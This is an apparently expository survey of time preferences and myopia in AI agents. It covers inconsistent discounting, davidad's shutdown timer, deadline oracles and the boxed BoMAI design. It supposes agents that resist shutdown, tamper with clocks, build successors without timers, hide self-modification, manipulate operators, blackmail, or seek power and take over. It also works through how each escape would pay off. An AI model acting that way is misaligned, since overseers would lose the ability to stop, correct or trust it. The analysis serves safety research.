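Hyperbolic discounting, under which people's preferences can reverse as a payment approaches, made the agent procrastinate at one setting. At every step, it planned to take the small reward once more and then start along the path, but it never started. Under power discounting, the agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, then began to collect the large ones, and eventually followed the path all the time. It received a total reward of 15,412 and kept to its plans throughout.

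These runs demonstrate the behaviour, but their parameter values are doubtful. Lamont and colleagues report that agents with a larger hyperbolic parameter κ were more far-sighted, but in their formula a larger κ means less patience. The agent procrastinated at κ = 1.8, when according to the formula it should have set off at once. Their power weights raise a similar doubt, because under them the large reward should have been worth the wait from the start.

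The formula does produce procrastination if κ is higher. At κ = 10, setting off immediately is worth 1,000/51, or about 19.6. Taking 4 first and setting off one step later is worth 4 + 1,000/61, or about 20.4. Waiting two steps is worth only about 18.4. The agent therefore always plans to start at the next step, as the simulated agent did.

Theoretical work since 2024 mostly avoids the problem by assuming a consistent rule. Wyeth and Hutter give each date a fixed weight, which guarantees consistency, and require the weights to have a finite sum, which keeps the total finite. They then replace the sum of rewards with more general utility functions over the agent's whole history. They require these functions to be continuous so that a best policy exists. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference.

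Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a constant γ for an agent that predicts the rewards of its actions directly, without building a model of its environment. The agent uses a sliding window, looking only H steps ahead at any time, but they choose H so that very little weight lies beyond it. They extend their results to other consistent rules, of the general form in Hutter, Quarel and Catt's textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but only if the weights fall at least as fast as under some constant γ. This excludes power weights, under which the effective horizon grows without limit. The designer still has to choose how far ahead the agent looks, a choice that troubled Hutter in 2003.

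### An agent that foresees its own change of mind

The agent that waits forever makes the same mistake at every step, because it believes it will stop at the next one. To model an agent that avoids this mistake, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's future selves as separate players in a game, each choosing one action and each with its own weights. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player would want to change if the others kept theirs.

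With the two-step window, the agent should stop now if it expects to wait at the next step, because any later payoff is outside the window, and it should wait if it expects to stop at the next step. Stopping and waiting therefore alternate in equilibrium. In one of these patterns the agent stops at step 0 and gets 1/2, and in the other it waits once and gets 2/3. It prefers the second at the start, so foresight raises its payoff from 0 to 2/3.

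Foresight doesn't always help this much. The agent needs to know exactly how its weights will change, and there may be several equilibria with no obvious way to choose between them. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use a consistent rule. They also show that sometimes no single set of weights fits the agent's choices, so we can't always describe it as an ordinary discounter with a different horizon.

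An agent that can't trust its future self may try to restrict it. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to a recovering alcoholic who pours away alcohol in the morning to avoid temptation in the evening. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) apply the idea to advanced AI in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. In their example, an agent divides the value of a payment t days away by 1+t. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday they will be worth 16 and 15, so it will take the 16. The agent would therefore give up as much as 2 units on Monday to commit itself to waiting.

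An AI system might be able to do this by changing its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could divide by 1+t+m instead, where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the payments are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, the same as on Monday, and the agent waits. This agrees with the consistency theorem because the new rule fixes each date's weight at its value on the day of the change.

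The same modification would turn a sliding window into a fixed deadline. If an agent with a two-step window fixed its weights at step 0, it would care only about steps 0 and 1. In the waiting example, it would stop at step 1, get 2/3, and have no motive to act after that. A designer might choose a sliding window so that an agent keeps working indefinitely without looking far ahead, but a foresighted agent that could rewrite itself would have a reason to undo that choice.

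An agent with a constant γ does not have this reason to change itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can change their own policy or goal at any step in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They prove that such an agent has no incentive to make a harmful change if it foresees how the change would affect its later behaviour and judges the results by its current goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about changes to the agent's discounting as well as its goal. Both results assume a constant γ, so the agent's future self ranks plans as the agent does now. An agent with inconsistent discount weights can meet the same two conditions and still gain by changing itself.

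The agent might not change its preferences, at least not immediately. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that its designers may have prevented such changes, or that it may inherently dislike them. It could also bind its future self by other means, such as leaving it with fewer resources or less information, so that it does better by following the old plan. More worryingly, it might hide its ability to modify itself until people can no longer control it.

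Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AI system's preferences emerge unpredictably, they will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This argument has the same weakness as counting possible goals, since we can't infer how likely training is to produce an inconsistent rule from the number of inconsistent rules. They also advise designers who can choose how an agent discounts to pick a consistent rule. This advice is easier to defend, because a consistent rule removes one reason for the agent to work against its own later choices.

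## The shutdown timer: an agent that values nothing after a deadline

A fixed deadline keeps an agent's plans consistent, but it gives the agent no reason to stop running once the deadline has passed. In a December 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a researcher who writes as davidad described a way to give it a reason. The agent earns reward for a task up to a set step, then receives a large penalty unless it has switched itself off. davidad presumed the idea wasn't new but thought more people should know about it.

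### A penalty for still running

The basic component is a time-bounded utility function, which has a length τ (tau) and a reward function for each step from 0 to τ−1. The same action can therefore earn reward at one step and nothing at another. A designer can join two of these functions end to end, and the agent's total is the sum of the two parts.

The shutdown timer joins a task of τ steps to a single check at step τ. Let a be the lowest reward the task can give in one step and b the highest. If the agent is off at the check, it loses nothing. If it is still running, it loses

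C × τ × (b − a),

where C is a number above 1 that the designer picks. Since τ(b−a) is the largest possible difference between two task totals, the penalty is C times as large as anything the agent could gain on the task.

davidad proves that the best policy shuts down in time with probability at least 1−1/C, provided that some policy is certain to do so:

1. A policy that is certain to shut down in time gets at least τa, because at worst it receives the lowest reward at every step.
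2. A policy that fails to shut down with probability q gets at most τb − qCτ(b−a).
3. If q is greater than 1/C, the expected penalty is more than τ(b−a), so this second total is less than τb − τ(b−a), which equals τa.
4. The first policy is then better, so a policy with q above 1/C can't be the best one.

Suppose the task lasts 10 steps, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and C is 100. The penalty for still running at the check is then 1,000, and the task can yield a total reward of at most 10. A policy with a 2% chance of still running at the check has an expected total of at most 10 − 20 = −10, while an agent that switched off at once would get at least 0. The expected total is negative whenever that chance exceeds 1%, so the best policy shuts down with probability at least 99%.

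In most situations the agent would be more careful than that. It accepts a risk only in exchange for reward, and one extra unit of reward makes up for a risk of at most 0.1%. It would accept a risk close to 1% only if it would otherwise lose nearly all of the task's value.

The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't discount. With γ = 0.5, at step 0 a penalty of 1,000 at step 10 counts for only about 0.98, so the agent would break its own off switch for one unit of reward. If the agent discounts, the designer has to set a larger penalty.

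The proof would still work if the check lasted longer than one step, but a long check would give the agent a reason to stop people from switching it back on. In an online discussion of a similar agent, which would earn money for a day and then maximize its chance of being off, one critic suggested that the most reliable way to prevent a restart would be to end the world. With a one-step check, the agent needs to be off only at that step and gives no weight to what people do with it later.

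A reinforcement learning program can learn this kind of behaviour if it receives the current time as an input. Many such programs estimate a quantity Q, the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. With a timer, Q also depends on the time t:

Q(t, s, a) = R(t, s, a) + the expected value of the best Q(t+1, s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and Q is zero once the check is over. This is the backward induction of the workshop example, written for a program that learns from experience. Without t, the program would have to act the same way in the same situation at step 2 and at step 9, so it couldn't learn to work at one and switch off at the other.

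### Why the agent leaves its clock alone

In Thornley's shutdown problem, an agent may have reason to influence whoever could press the shutdown button. davidad describes earlier attempts at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to write a goal that changes when someone flips a switch. The agents tended to prefer one switch position and to manipulate people to get it. With a timer, the change comes at step τ whatever anyone does, including the agent, so there is no decision for the agent to influence.

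The agent could still tamper with its clock, but its present goal gives it a reason to leave the clock alone and even to protect it. Suppose that at step 8 it considers setting the clock back five steps. The clock would then read step 5 when the check arrives, and the agent would still be working. Under its present goal, that extra work has no value and being caught running carries a penalty of 1,000.

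This reasoning holds only if the agent's goal refers to the actual time. If the reward depended on the clock's reading instead, the agent could stop the clock at step 5 and collect up to one unit per step for as long as the agent ran. The clock is presumably right during training, so both goals lead to the same behaviour there, and we can't tell from training alone which one the agent has learned.

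Some proposals would therefore make the clock hard to change. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post about a time-limited AI system, suggests special hardware that measures time locally by an unalterable physical process, perhaps radioactive decay. Another suggestion, from an online discussion, is to launch a space probe ten years in advance and have it broadcast the time with a cryptographic signature. The agent would accept only signed times, so to forge one it would have to break the signature or catch up with the probe. Blocking the signal might be easier, so the designer would also have to make the agent treat a missing signal as a reason to stop.

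### What the agent does before the deadline

An agent with a deadline can still want resources that are useful before it. davidad gives the example of a laundry-folding robot with a 10-minute horizon. If taking over the world requires at least a day, the robot has no reason to begin. But if it could make itself safe from shutdown in two minutes, that would be worthwhile when it thought the chance of being switched off early was more than 20%.

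The 20% threshold comes from comparing eight minutes of folding for certain with ten minutes that the robot might lose entirely. If an early shutdown instead came at a random moment, possibly while the robot was still securing itself, the threshold would be about 59%, because a robot that started folding right away would usually have folded some laundry before the shutdown.

A deadline can affect when an agent spends its savings. Suppose another agent starts with 100 units of timber, fish or money. Whatever it leaves unspent grows by 10% per step, and its utility at each step is the amount it spends. Waiting one step multiplies the discounted value of a unit by 1.1γ, so waiting is worthwhile if γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

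At γ = 0.9, each step of waiting reduces the discounted value by 1%, so the agent spends all 100 units at once, with or without a cutoff. At γ = 0.95, each step of waiting raises the value by 4.5%. Without a cutoff, waiting one more step is always better, as in the workshop example, so the agent may never spend anything. With a cutoff after T steps, it saves everything until the last step that counts and then spends it all:

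| Cutoff T | Agent spends at | Amount spent | Value at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | step 9 | 236 | 149 |
| 20 | step 19 | 612 | 231 |
| 50 | step 49 | 10,672 | 864 |
| none | never | 0 | 0 |

The deadline stops the agent from postponing forever, but the agent leaves nothing behind. If people want to use the forest or the fishery afterwards, the designer has to add a term to the agent's goal that values what remains. Such a term works badly in this example, because the agent still spends everything if a leftover unit counts for less than a unit spent at the last step, and never spends anything if it counts for more.

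Diminishing returns would make the spending smoother, but the agent would still use up its stock by the deadline. If utility were the logarithm of the amount spent, an agent that didn't discount would spend 1/n of its stock with n steps left. With a 20-step deadline, it would spend 5% at the first step, half of what remained at the 19th, and the rest at the 20th.

Saving also changes when the agent most wants to avoid shutdown. An agent that earns the same utility at every step has less to lose as its deadline approaches. But the saver with T = 20 and γ = 0.95 has 556 unspent units at step 18, and it would lose all of them if it were shut down then. If it can't prevent the shutdown, its best response is to spend early. If the risk of shutdown is above about 4.3% per step, it should spend the whole stock immediately, because the risk outweighs the 4.5% gain from waiting.

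In this example the agent has to choose between growing its stock and using it. In other cases one action might do both, as when a factory's normal work also brings it customers, data and machines. Then even an agent that cares about only one step at a time would accumulate resources as a by-product. If its capacity grew by 10% per step, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps, and a shorter horizon would not slow the growth.

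### Trade with agents that care about later

In a comment on the proposal, one reader pointed out that people and other agents who care about next year might help the laundry robot now in return for something later. For instance, the robot could build a long-lived AI system that seizes resources, and promise those resources to whoever helps it fold laundry in the next ten minutes.

Trade can lead an impatient agent to serve a buyer's long-term plans without making the agent any more patient. In the saving example, the agent with γ = 0.9 would spend its 100 units at once. A buyer with γ = 0.99 who plans to let the stock grow for ten steps values it at 259 × 0.904, or about 235. If the buyer can pay immediately in something the agent values equally, any price between 100 and 235 leaves both better off. This trade is harmless and even preserves the stock, but the agent might sell a different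 buyer something dangerous, such as access to a power grid.

davidad accepted the objection and added it to the post. The reply is that the timer only avoids creating a new incentive for long-term power-seeking. It doesn't remove incentives that the environment already offers, and people with long-term aims could offer the same deal to any worker with short-term ones. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that a designer can't infer the scale of an agent's plans from its deadline alone.

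Another commenter noted that the buyer needn't be patient either. If many agents have short, overlapping periods of activity, each could sell to the next, and together they could pursue a plan that none of them would be active long enough to see finished. This works only if each agent expects the next to pay.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a way for time-limited agents to cooperate even without compensating each other. In its example, the agent at each step can press a button that benefits it but harms the agent at the next step. Each agent would be 9 units better off if nobody pressed. An agent might reason that its predecessor thinks as it does, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too. This reasoning is called superrationality. An agent that considers only the effects of its own action would press the button anyway, because its choice can't change what its predecessor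 did.

The same disagreement arose in an online discussion of an AI system that trades shares, in which a new copy starts each morning and cares only about that day's profit. One participant argued that copies that set up good trades for their successors would earn more per day in the long run. Another replied that each copy could take what yesterday's copy had left and leave nothing for tomorrow's, since yesterday's copy can't take its help back. The second argument is right for agents that care only about their own day and the effects of their own actions. It is less clear whether training would produce such agents, because training rewards whatever earns the most, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

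### Doubts about the time and about being off

An agent may never be completely sure what time it is. If its utility stops at the deadline, this uncertainty makes it keep working past the deadline. Even an agent that is 99% sure the deadline has passed will continue, because working gains it something if the deadline hasn't passed and loses it nothing if it has.

The penalty reverses this. In the ten-step example, the agent can gain at most 10 units by continuing and loses 1,000 if it misses the check. It therefore switches off as soon as it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that this is its last opportunity, however much work is left. An inaccurate clock makes the agent less useful, but that is a much less serious fault than running past the deadline.

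The agent's doubt about whether it has really shut down is harder to deal with. One commenter argued that the agent would want to keep control over the world after its apparent shutdown, so that it could come back and complete the shutdown if something had gone wrong. The definition of shutdown would have to rule out every such form of influence, while the agent would be looking for one that the definition had missed.

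davidad replied that the proof assumes a policy that shuts down with certainty, and an agent with such a policy needs no insurance. The commenter answered that a sensible agent never treats anything as certain. Fortunately the theorem doesn't fail abruptly without this assumption. If the most reliable policy available has a probability ε of failing, the same steps show that the best policy fails with probability at most 1/C + ε. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the agent still shuts down in time at least 98.9% of the time.

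The agent's motive to insure itself is a bigger problem than the weaker bound. davidad guessed that removing a small remaining risk wouldn't be worth building a successor to do it. In the example, removing a 0.1% risk is worth one unit, as much as a perfect step of work. If the designer raises C to 10,000 to get a stronger guarantee, removing the same risk is worth 100 units, ten times the value of the entire task. A larger penalty thus strengthens the theoretical guarantee of shutdown but gives the agent more reason to take extreme precautions, so the designer shouldn't ask for much more reliability than the off switch can provide.

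The commenter also doubted that the time and effort required would restrain the agent, because an agent that finishes its task with half a day left has nothing better to do than look for tiny improvements in its chance of success. davidad agreed that it might help to combine the timer with a goal that the agent can fully satisfy, and then have it use as little energy as possible. This would give an idle agent a reason to stop looking for improvements, though the designer would have to decide what counts as good enough for both the task and the shutdown.

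### Successors without a deadline

The timer is part of the agent's own goal, and the agent has no reason to give the same goal to anything it builds. Suppose the laundry robot has 10 minutes left and can spend one of them writing a helper program that doubles its folding speed. It then gets 18 minutes' worth of folding done instead of 10. Giving the helper a timer would take another ten seconds and reduce the total by 20 seconds' worth of folding. The robot doesn't value anything the helper does after the deadline, so it leaves the timer out.

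The robot won't remove its own timer, because under its present goal the changed robot would incur the penalty. But a separate program that keeps running doesn't trigger the penalty unless the definition of shutdown covers that program.

The obvious remedy is to count the agent as off only if everything it has started is off too. The agent then has a reason to build helpers that stop on time. But it also has many more things to be unsure about, and each adds to the remaining risk it wants to insure against. If it has sent instructions to a thousand computers, checking that all of them have stopped may take more work than the original task.

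Someone also has to decide what counts as the agent and when it is off. An AI agent may run as several copies at once, call a model on another company's servers, and train or modify other models as part of its work. It could count as off when the current computation ends, when no copy is running, or only when nobody has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). A critic of shutdown-seeking agents raised these issues in an online discussion and argued that any definition good enough to resolve them would already solve much of the safety problem. He added that selection works against such schemes, because if an agent makes many variants of itself, the ones still running after the deadline are those whose timers failed.

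A defender replied that a capable agent would worry about losing control of its successors just as people do, and would therefore make them want to shut down. This applies only to trouble a successor could cause before the deadline, because an agent with a timer has no reason to worry about what happens later.

### Imitation

Some tasks have long-term aims built into them. If an agent's reward depends on acting as a particular person would, and that person is building a career or a company, the best imitation includes steps towards those aims. An agent with a ten-minute horizon may then send emails that make sense only as part of a five-year plan. davidad lists this as a limitation that the timer does not correct.

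A designer can avoid the problem by choosing tasks that don't involve imitation, but this rules out many tasks. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and many of those people had plans. The deadline limits what the agent gets credit for, but the agent still copies people who had no such deadline.

### Nobody can press the timer

The timer doesn't let people correct the agent before the deadline. The agent will switch off at the end of the day, but if people notice at noon that it is doing damage, it has a reason to stop them from interfering. After a commenter made this point, davidad revised the post's conclusion to say that the construction is hardly a form of corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction) and belongs under "bounded optimisation" instead. More recent work on shutdown, such as Thornley's POST proposal, tries to let people choose when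 the agent shuts down.

The penalty somewhat weakens the agent's resistance to shutdown. At step 4 of the ten-step task, the agent has at most 6 units left to earn. If resisting shutdown would raise its risk of missing the check by 0.6 percentage points, the added expected penalty would cancel that gain. If the agent believes its off switch fails 1% of the time, the expected penalty is 10 units, which is more than it could still earn. It would then prefer people to shut it down reliably straight away, and might provoke them into doing so, which Thornley's definition of the problem also rules out.

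People can regain some control by keeping the runs short. The agent works for a set time and stops, and someone then decides whether to start it again and for how long. People can shorten the runs as agents become more dangerous. davidad agreed that this could work if training doesn't pass credit from one run back to the previous one, since otherwise an agent could learn to influence the decision to restart it.

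davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft plan for using very capable AI systems safely, uses timers at two levels. A top-level agent runs for a matter of days, and human operators decide whether to redeploy it. That agent hands most tasks to narrower agents with much tighter limits, and decides by itself whether to start those again. The plan also calls for formal verification, a mathematical proof about how the trained policy will behave, to catch a policy whose real goal differs from the intended one. In March 2024 davidad described the draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to a later programme called Safeguarded AI.

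Using a series of short runs brings back the problem of what each run leaves for the next. In the saving example, the first agent with a 20-step deadline spends the entire stock at step 19, leaving nothing for the second agent. The people who redeploy the agent have a longer horizon than it does, so they have to protect whatever they want to last, either by keeping it out of the agent's reach or by rewarding the agent for preserving it.

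### An oracle with an expiry date

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* argues that a deadline could remove an AI's incentive to deceive people, because deception takes time to benefit the AI. The paper's agent is an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and its designers believe its goal is to answer them truthfully. At a set time, its utility drops to zero and stays there. To gain from deception, the oracle must first think of a strategy, then give up some utility while carrying it out, and only later collects a much larger amount. If the deadline comes before that gain, the oracle gets nothing from the strategy.

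The post also suggests that the oracle might reveal such a strategy. A plan that the oracle won't have time to use is worthless to it, but telling people about the plan could earn it some utility now. A time-limited oracle might even help people monitor other AI systems.

This second claim leaves out what people might do with the information. Suppose the oracle earns one unit per step until its utility stops at step 80. At step 30 it thinks of a plan that would pay off at step 130, and describing the plan truthfully would earn it 5 extra units. If people responded by shutting it down, it would lose the 49 units it could still earn in steps 31 to 79, so it would stay silent if the chance of shutdown were above about 10%. At step 75 it would lose only 4 units, so it would describe the plan even if shutdown were certain.

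People who want such confessions should therefore ask near the deadline, or promise in advance not to punish the oracle for them and give it a reason to believe the promise. The deadline doesn't deter quick deceptions, because a false answer that persuades someone within a minute can benefit the oracle well before step 80.

The oracle has no penalty for running on, so after step 80 it is indifferent between all actions, including switching off. It might stop, keep answering, or do something else, depending on how it breaks ties. If it has any doubt that the deadline has passed, it acts as if it hasn't, because only then do its actions affect its utility. A shutdown check at the end would give it a definite preference.

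### How short is short enough?

A participant in one online discussion argued that shortening an agent's horizon does not always make it safer. An agent with good goals does best with a long horizon, and shortening it makes the agent worse, because it will use up lasting resources for a brief benefit. For an agent with bad goals, shortening the horizon helps only once it is too short for large-scale damage.

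The saving example can put numbers on this. Suppose people benefit from whatever the agent spends, and γ is 0.95. An agent with bad goals could take over in 30 steps and would get nothing from the takeover until step 30, the thirty-first step of the run. The table shows what each horizon would mean for a good agent and a bad one:

| Horizon T | Good agent delivers | Bad agent has time to benefit from a takeover |
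|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,672 | yes |
| 31 | 1,745 | yes |
| 30 | 1,586 | no |
| 5 | 146 | no |

Shortening the horizon from 50 steps to 31 removes more than four fifths of the benefit to people without protecting them at all. They are fully protected once the horizon is down to 30 steps. In reality nobody knows the exact threshold, so a cautious designer would choose a horizon well below 30 and give up still more of the benefit.

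The safe horizon also depends on how capable the agent is. If a more capable agent could take over in five steps, the horizon would have to be five steps or fewer, and a good agent could then deliver at most 146 units. The participant thought a sufficiently capable system could do a lot of damage within hours, and that even a horizon of seconds would carry some risk. Similarly, davidad concluded that any combination of abilities and time that would let an agent save the world would also let it take control of the world. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would probably prefer to take control and secure that goal until its deadline, and people might not be able to repair the damage afterwards.

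Even if developers start with a very short horizon and lengthen it gradually while watching the agent, its behaviour may change suddenly. An agent that searches for plans could find nothing harmful in a hundred runs, then, given one more step, find a way of manipulating people that it had never considered. The earlier runs would have given no warning, because the agent had no harmful plan to hide at those horizons.

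## Boxed Myopic AI: episodes in a sealed room

A deadline protects people only if the agent can't do serious harm before then, and nobody knows how long a capable agent would need. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes ending the agent's horizon with an event instead of at a fixed time. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which ends when someone opens the door.

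BoMAI is a variant of AIXI, an agent that maximizes reward over its whole lifetime. Such an agent would do best by taking control of whatever determines its reward and stopping people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues call this reward hijacking and consider it the correct behaviour for a reward maximizer, but they designed BoMAI to be an exception.

### The room and the door

At each step, BoMAI displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but the computer ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again. The design assumes that no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

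BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so nothing that happens outside can raise the total BoMAI was maximizing. An operator is needed only for tasks that no program can score, such as proposing a promising line of research, and not as a safeguard.

Without the sealed room, a short horizon would not be enough to keep the agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step, or 60 in total. An agent with access to the outside world might spend 30 steps gaining control of its reward, earning nothing, and then collect the maximum of 1 per step for the remaining 70 steps, or 70 in total.

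The sealed room would not be enough without the short horizon either. Suppose the agent can give up 10 units of reward in this episode to persuade the operator to do something outside the room that raises the agent's reward in the next episode from 60 to 100. This is worthwhile if the agent counts both episodes, because it gives up 10 units to gain 40.

| Design | Work honestly | Seek power outside |
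|---|---|---|
| 100-step episode, no room | 60 | 70 |
| Room, agent counts this episode and the next | 120 | 150 |
| Room, agent counts only this episode | 60 | 50 |

In the first design, people could also make the agent safe by shortening the episode to fewer than 75 steps. But if a more capable agent needed only 10 steps to take control, the limit would fall to 25. Tying the end of the episode to the door removes the need to estimate this limit, because the agent's reward then stops before its influence on the outside world begins, however fast it is.

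BoMAI keeps to its plans within an episode because the episode ends at a fixed time. It gives the next episode no weight until that episode starts, so it begins each episode with no earlier plan to abandon.

### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI has to learn how its actions affect its reward. Like AIXI, it starts with a huge set of world-models (programs that predict observations and rewards) and learns which are probable. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable model and follows the best plan according to it, whereas AIXI averages over all the models.

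BoMAI also has to explore, or it might never discover a better way of working. An agent that explored by itself could be dangerous. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post, Cohen remarks that a curious agent might try killing everyone to check whether that was a cheat code. A human mentor therefore chooses all the actions in BoMAI's exploratory episodes. An episode is more likely to be exploratory the more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, about either the world or the mentor's policy.

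Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's role shrinks over time. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. In each episode, it expects to gain at least the probability of exploring times the information that exploring would bring. The probability is proportional to that information, up to a maximum of 1, so the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum.

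The mentor can still never leave for good without giving up the guarantee of further improvement. If the probability in episode i were i^(−0.6), for example, the squares of the probabilities would have a finite sum, but the mentor would control about 626 of the first million episodes, and that number would keep growing.

The main performance theorem is that in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Its predictions become accurate for both the mentor's policy and its own, and it picks the one with the higher predicted reward. Cohen and colleagues expect, speculatively, that BoMAI will do far better than any person, because people don't learn everything they could from their observations.

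These results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities BoMAI considers. The assumption about the world is mild, since it only requires that a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate the world. But to satisfy it, BoMAI has to consider an enormous number of models.

### What the agent believes about its reward

The causal argument shows that outside power is useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI will ignore outside power only if it believes this. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that belief. One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator enters, and another as the number later stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models fit all the evidence. Under the second model, the reward isn't final when the door opens, so BoMAI could gain by influencing what people do afterwards.

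Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe a more general version of this ambiguity. When people give an agent a large reward to tell it that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. They discuss several approaches to the problem, including myopia, and their main concerns about each.

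BoMAI deals with the ambiguity by changing the initial probabilities of its models. Each model has unlimited memory for computations between episodes, when it can't output rewards, but only a limited number of memory cells during an episode. Its initial probability is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1, for every cell in that limited memory. If a model's reward depends on later events outside the room, it has to compute those events within the limited memory, before it outputs the reward. A model whose reward depends only on the room can wait until the episode is over to compute what happens outside.

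With β = 0.1, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts out 10²⁰ times less probable, other things being equal. If the two models always make the same predictions about what actually happens, the evidence never changes this ratio, and BoMAI never picks the larger one.

The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. The assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. The safety theorem then takes three steps:

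1. After enough episodes, the model that BoMAI picks is accurate.
2. If β is small enough, the model it picks very probably ends up using no more memory than the true one.
3. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one is benign.

As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. At any particular β, some chance of failure remains.

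A small β also slows learning, because it favours crude models over the true one. Suppose a crude model needs 100 fewer cells than the true model, and each episode's evidence doubles the true model's probability relative to the crude model's. The true model then becomes more probable after about 330 episodes at β = 0.1, and after about 660 at β = 0.01. A designer who wants a stronger guarantee must therefore wait longer before it applies.

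The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten standard reinforcement learning tasks and, for each, found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Network width generally rose with the number of variables describing the task, from 8 units for a task with 3 variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400 units. They also compared different tasks, while the assumption concerns different models of the same room. They call this evidence preliminary and suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

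The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), also penalizes the number of internal states in the program. Doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a memory cell, so without this change a model could avoid some of the penalty by storing information in its states.

### A guarantee about the long run

The safety theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes indifferent to outside power. Cohen and colleagues offer a plausible argument, separate from the proof, that this would happen early. The mentor can quickly teach BoMAI that reward stops when the door opens, but BoMAI would need much longer to learn enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. In a follow-up post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen agrees that the result "leaves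 something to be desired" and adds that lifetime safety seems very hard to prove for any agent.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the draft that a theorem about the limit could follow from trial and error alone, without any special treatment of memory. Any model that wrongly predicts what actually happens loses probability, so BoMAI can act on such a model only finitely many times. But the trials might include attempts to gain power, and one success could be irreversible. Cohen replied that, in the proof, BoMAI comes to reject the dangerous models without ever testing them. This is an advantage, but it depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, and the theorem still allows mistakes before the limit.

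Christiano also found a flaw in the draft's initial probabilities, which penalized slow models instead of large ones. A program could calculate its predictions for a vast number of episodes in advance and store them in a table, so the penalty would have had no effect in the time any agent could run. Cohen agreed, and the published version uses the memory penalty instead.

Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Planning would also be unmanageable, since even with only two possible actions per step, a 100-step episode has about 10³⁰ action sequences. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers can transfer the same features to practical systems, just as game-playing programs built on an exhaustive search method that was itself impractical. Such a system would need its own safety analysis, since the theorems cover only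 the ideal agent. More practical work has kept the short horizon in training without the sealed room. *MONA* (2025), for example, optimizes each action only for its own immediate reward.

### The operator's approval

BoMAI has no incentive to seek power outside the room, but it does have an incentive to influence the person who enters its reward. If a convincing wrong answer would earn 0.9 and a correct one 0.8, it gives the wrong one. Wei Dai, commenting on the draft, objected to describing the agent as "benign", since BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind if that brought the maximum reward. The published title uses "unambitious" instead.

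Because the episode ends when the door opens, BoMAI also has an incentive to keep the door shut. In Dai's example, the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, saying so will make the operator leave, so BoMAI gets more reward by answering no. With 90 steps left and a reward of 0.6 per step, it would lose 54 units of reward by telling the truth. An agent with a shutdown timer has no such incentive, because nobody can move its deadline.

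The zero reward after an early exit creates this motive, but the causal argument requires only that events inside the room fix the remaining rewards before the door opens. A designer could instead fill the remaining steps with the average reward so far. BoMAI would then lose little by sending the operator to hospital, but after a good start it might gain by getting the operator to leave before the average fell.

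Cohen and colleagues argue that deception inside the room is not a catastrophe, so people can learn from it and adjust the procedure. After people discover that an answer was wrong, a better-informed team could enter the room and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. Dai replied that this argument might be misleading too, so the team would need an argument against it, and so on, producing a tree of arguments that grows exponentially.

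The paper treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat because it doesn't care about the outside world. But it can cause that damage only through the operator, who can prevent it by taking no action outside the room.

### After the door opens

The answers are useful only because people act on them after the episode, and BoMAI gives no weight to the results. The cutoff leaves it with no motive to cause harm outside the room or to prevent it. If two answers earn the same reward and one would lead to a disaster, BoMAI has no preference between them, and if the disastrous one earns slightly more, it picks that one.

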